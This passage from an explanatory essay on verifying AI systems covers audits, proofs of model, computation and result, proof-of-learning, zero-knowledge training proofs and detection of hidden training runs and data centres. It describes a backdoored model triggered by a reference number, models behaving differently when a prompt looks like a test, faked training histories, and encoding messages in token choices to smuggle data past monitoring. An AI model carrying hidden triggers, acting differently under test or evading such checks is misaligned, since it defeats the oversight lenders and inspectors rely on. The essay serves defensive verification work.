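Whether the findings hold for this input is a statistical question. If the auditor drew the 1,000 files at random from similar applicants, the model's true rate of agreement with the panel is probably between 95 and 97 per cent. But that rate is an average across all applicants. Suppose 50 of the files came from self-employed people and the model matched the panel on only 30 of them, or 60 per cent. It would then have matched on 930 of the other 950, or 98 per cent. A "decline" for a self-employed applicant would therefore deserve much less trust than the overall rate would justify. The lender can ask for results by group and send applicants from poorly tested groups to a human.

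If each of the first five premises has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 5 per cent, which would lower the lender's confidence in the answer from 96 to about 91 per cent. If someone is cheating deliberately, the weakest point matters more than the average. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational violator attacks whichever part of a verification system is least likely to catch it, so the whole system is about as good as that part.

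### How the guarantees come apart

Each guarantee can hold while another fails. Several cases in the table involve companies that offered no proofs, so the entries show which guarantees would have held.

| Holds | Fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of model, for the weights | Proof of model, for the configuration | vLLM ran the official Kimi K2 weights but left a marker out of the prompt |
| Proof of model | Proof of computation | Anthropic's compiler fault in 2025 sometimes dropped the most probable token |
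| Proof of computation | Proof of model | The company correctly runs an 8-billion-parameter model under the larger model's name |
| Proof of model and proof of computation | Proof of result | The company tries 20 seeds and delivers the draw that says "decline" |
| Proof of result | Proof of model | An experimental Llama 4 Maverick earned its LMArena rank, but Meta released different weights |
| Proof of result | Proof of computation | A serving fault put Thai characters into Claude's answers, and users received them unaltered |

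Although the guarantees are logically separate, the evidence for one often depends on another. A hash alone doesn't show which weights a run used, so proof of model for a live answer needs a proof of the computation or attested hardware. Proof of result ties an answer to the record of a run, but without proof of computation, the company could have made up that record.

The lender also has to check that all the evidence concerns the same things. It might hold three documents:

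- Audit: C, findings
- Proof of the run: C, hash of the request, seed, hash of the output
- Receipt: hash of the request, the lender's one-time number, hash of the output

The commitment C must be the same in the audit and the proof. Both hashes must be the same in the proof and the receipt, and the output hash must match the text the lender received. Suppose C is 7f3a in the audit, for the large model, but 91c2 in the proof, for the small one. Both documents are valid, but the argument fails because the auditor never tested the model that produced the answer.

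Even an honest company can fail this comparison. An attested audit might contain a hash of the 16-bit weights, while a cryptographic proof commits to a whole-number version of them, so the two values never match. The simplest remedy is for the auditor to test the whole-number version.

### Hidden behaviour in the right model

An answer can be wrong even when all three guarantees hold. The model disagreed with the experts on 40 of the auditor's files, presumably with the right weights and no bugs. Test results may also not carry over to new cases because circumstances have changed. If the old files date from a period of low interest rates, they are a poor guide to applicants borrowing at high ones. A model might also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

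Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to deal with. Suppose someone trained the model to approve any application that contains one particular 12-digit reference number. There are a trillion such numbers, so a test on a million files, each with one random reference number, has about a one in a million chance of including the right one. The model's score would be unaffected, and proof of model would only show the lender that the same tampered weights were used every time. A theorem by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues implies that inspection can't always rule out hidden behaviour of this kind.

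The lender can still limit the damage. It can remove reference numbers before the model sees a file, compare the model's answer with one from an unrelated developer's model, and track which loans go unpaid. It can also ask who trained the model and on what data, which the commitment doesn't reveal.

### Proving where the weights came from

The framework by Balan and colleagues would let a user trace an answer back through six stages: raw data, data preparation, training, evaluation, use and the later removal of data from the model. They found that existing pipelines couldn't fully verify data preparation, so even a perfect proof of training would start from a dataset whose history was only partly proved.

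Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, is meant to show that a developer trained its model. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training and records which examples it used in between. The verifier picks random segments between saved states, repeats the training from the start of each, and checks that the resulting weights are close to those the developer saved at the end.

For example, a model might have a single weight w and predict y as wx. Each training step adds 0.1 × (y − wx) × x to the weight. If w is 2 and the example is x = 1, y = 5, the new weight is 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3. The verifier repeats the step and also gets 2.3.

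Suppose the developer stole a model whose weight is 2.9 and wants to claim that it trained the model itself. It invents the example x = 1, y = 11. The step gives 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.9, so the verifier repeats it, gets the same weight and confirms the false history. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer may be able to fake results it never computed, and they list as an open problem tests for code and data designed to fool such checks. One defence is to have the developer commit to all the data before public randomness sets the order, as ZkAudit does for small models. The invented example then produces the stolen weight only if it comes up when w is 2.

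In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to prove the training of much larger models. Before training, the developer commits to the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights. During training, its processors hash six sets of internal values per layer at every step, while devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines. The devices provide a record that the developer can't simply make up afterwards. The system would produce three kinds of proof:

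- A genesis proof, at the start. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it carried out one training step on them from the initial weights.
- Step proofs, whenever the auditor asks. The auditor chooses a step and a set of values, and the developer proves that a random sample of the values is correct. With 4,605 samples, an error in at least 1 per cent of the values escapes with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.
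- An attestation of limits. The developer commits in advance to a maximum, such as a total number of operations, and each step's proof adds to a running count and shows that the count is still below it.

The proofs would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the processors performed. Freivalds' test, the shortcut for checking matrix products, doesn't work for this arithmetic because it adds numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences would make honestly computed results fail. Checking random entries of the product one by one avoids the problem but takes more computation.

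Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a 100-million-dollar training run, mostly to make the processors give repeatable results. They measured the cost of repeatability on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight processors, but no one has built the whole system. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest, in their view, is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that adjusts the weights, for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, all of which leading developers increasingly use.

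Hardware errors also complicate auditing. By their figures, a run of ten million processor-hours would have between 100 and 1,000 random bit changes that no one notices at the time. A single change looks the same as deliberate tampering, so an auditor needs a way to tell a pattern of sabotage from random errors.

### Runs that nobody reported

Suppose an international agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and a company proves that its run stopped at 9 × 10²⁴. Even if the proof is sound, the company could have carried out a larger run in another building. Proofs of permitted runs, however many, don't establish compliance unless someone can also show that the list of runs is complete. Developers exploit the same gap on a smaller scale when they run a benchmark ten times and report only the best result.

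A proof also can't show how many copies of a model's weights exist or who has them, because every copy gives the same answers and matches the same commitment. A company could therefore withdraw a dangerous model from its public service and keep using it in private.

Baker and colleagues therefore divide the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks:

- Check that declared training and use happened as declared.
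- Check that the declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
- Check that known data centres did no large undeclared work.
- Check that there are no hidden data centres.

Proofs of model, computation and result help mainly with declared work. A claim about what a country has not done needs all four. Baker and colleagues build the system around computing because the alternatives are harder to count. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up hardly any space.

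One of their methods compares the hours that chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken:

expected chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second can do up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. At 50 per cent utilisation, the company's declared run should take 5 million hours on such chips. If power meters show 7 million chip-hours, 2 million are unexplained, enough for a hidden run of 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. But if the company's software was inefficient and reached only 36 per cent, the declared run needed 6.9 million chip-hours, which explains almost all of the total. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume high efficiency, so that companies can't hide work by claiming to be inefficient, and help honest operators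 reach that efficiency.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests a more direct measurement. A sensor outside the graphics processor first records the electric current the processor draws during permitted work. A monitor then raises an alarm when later current differs from the recorded pattern. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The experiment used one processor and a small model. The monitor can also fail without warning if the operator tampers with the original recording, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording closely.

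Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose instead to place a device at the data centre's boundary that hashes everything entering or leaving. An inspector later picks records for the operator to explain by replaying the declared work in a secure facility. As with spot checks on answers, checking a few thousand random records is enough to expose even rare false reports. The operator can observe every hash the inspector receives, so neither side has to trust a processor built by the other.

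This arrangement doesn't stop a hidden run, but it makes the results hard to take out of the building. A company could still encode a message in the answers by choosing between almost equally likely tokens. A 300-token answer with six such positions and two choices at each could carry six bits. Smuggling out the lender's 140-gigabyte model this way would take nearly 190 billion answers, but a short research finding would need very few.

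All these devices work only if inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider hidden sites the part of the problem most likely to become unmanageable. Public research has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a site equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 processors fits in a shipping container.

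These limits matter because a small site can do a lot of computation given enough time. At 50 per cent utilisation, 10,000 such processors would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days, and 1,000 would take less than eight months. The detection limit of 10,000 processors comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the analysis also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 processors.

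Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, network monitoring and physical sensors. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, through which people can sometimes reveal what sensors miss. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a secret run. These three layers need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about the run and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues judge that it will probably remain possible to evade the technical layers until research and testing have advanced a good deal.

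The task also gets harder while an agreement is in force. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so a limit that was safe at first may have to be lowered, and smaller sites then become a concern. Some research needs little computing at any time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that work on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between rival countries and finds that growth in computing shortens the time a secret project needs to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond after detecting it. In one of Gan's examples, the countries have sufficient reason to keep cooperating only until month 18.9.
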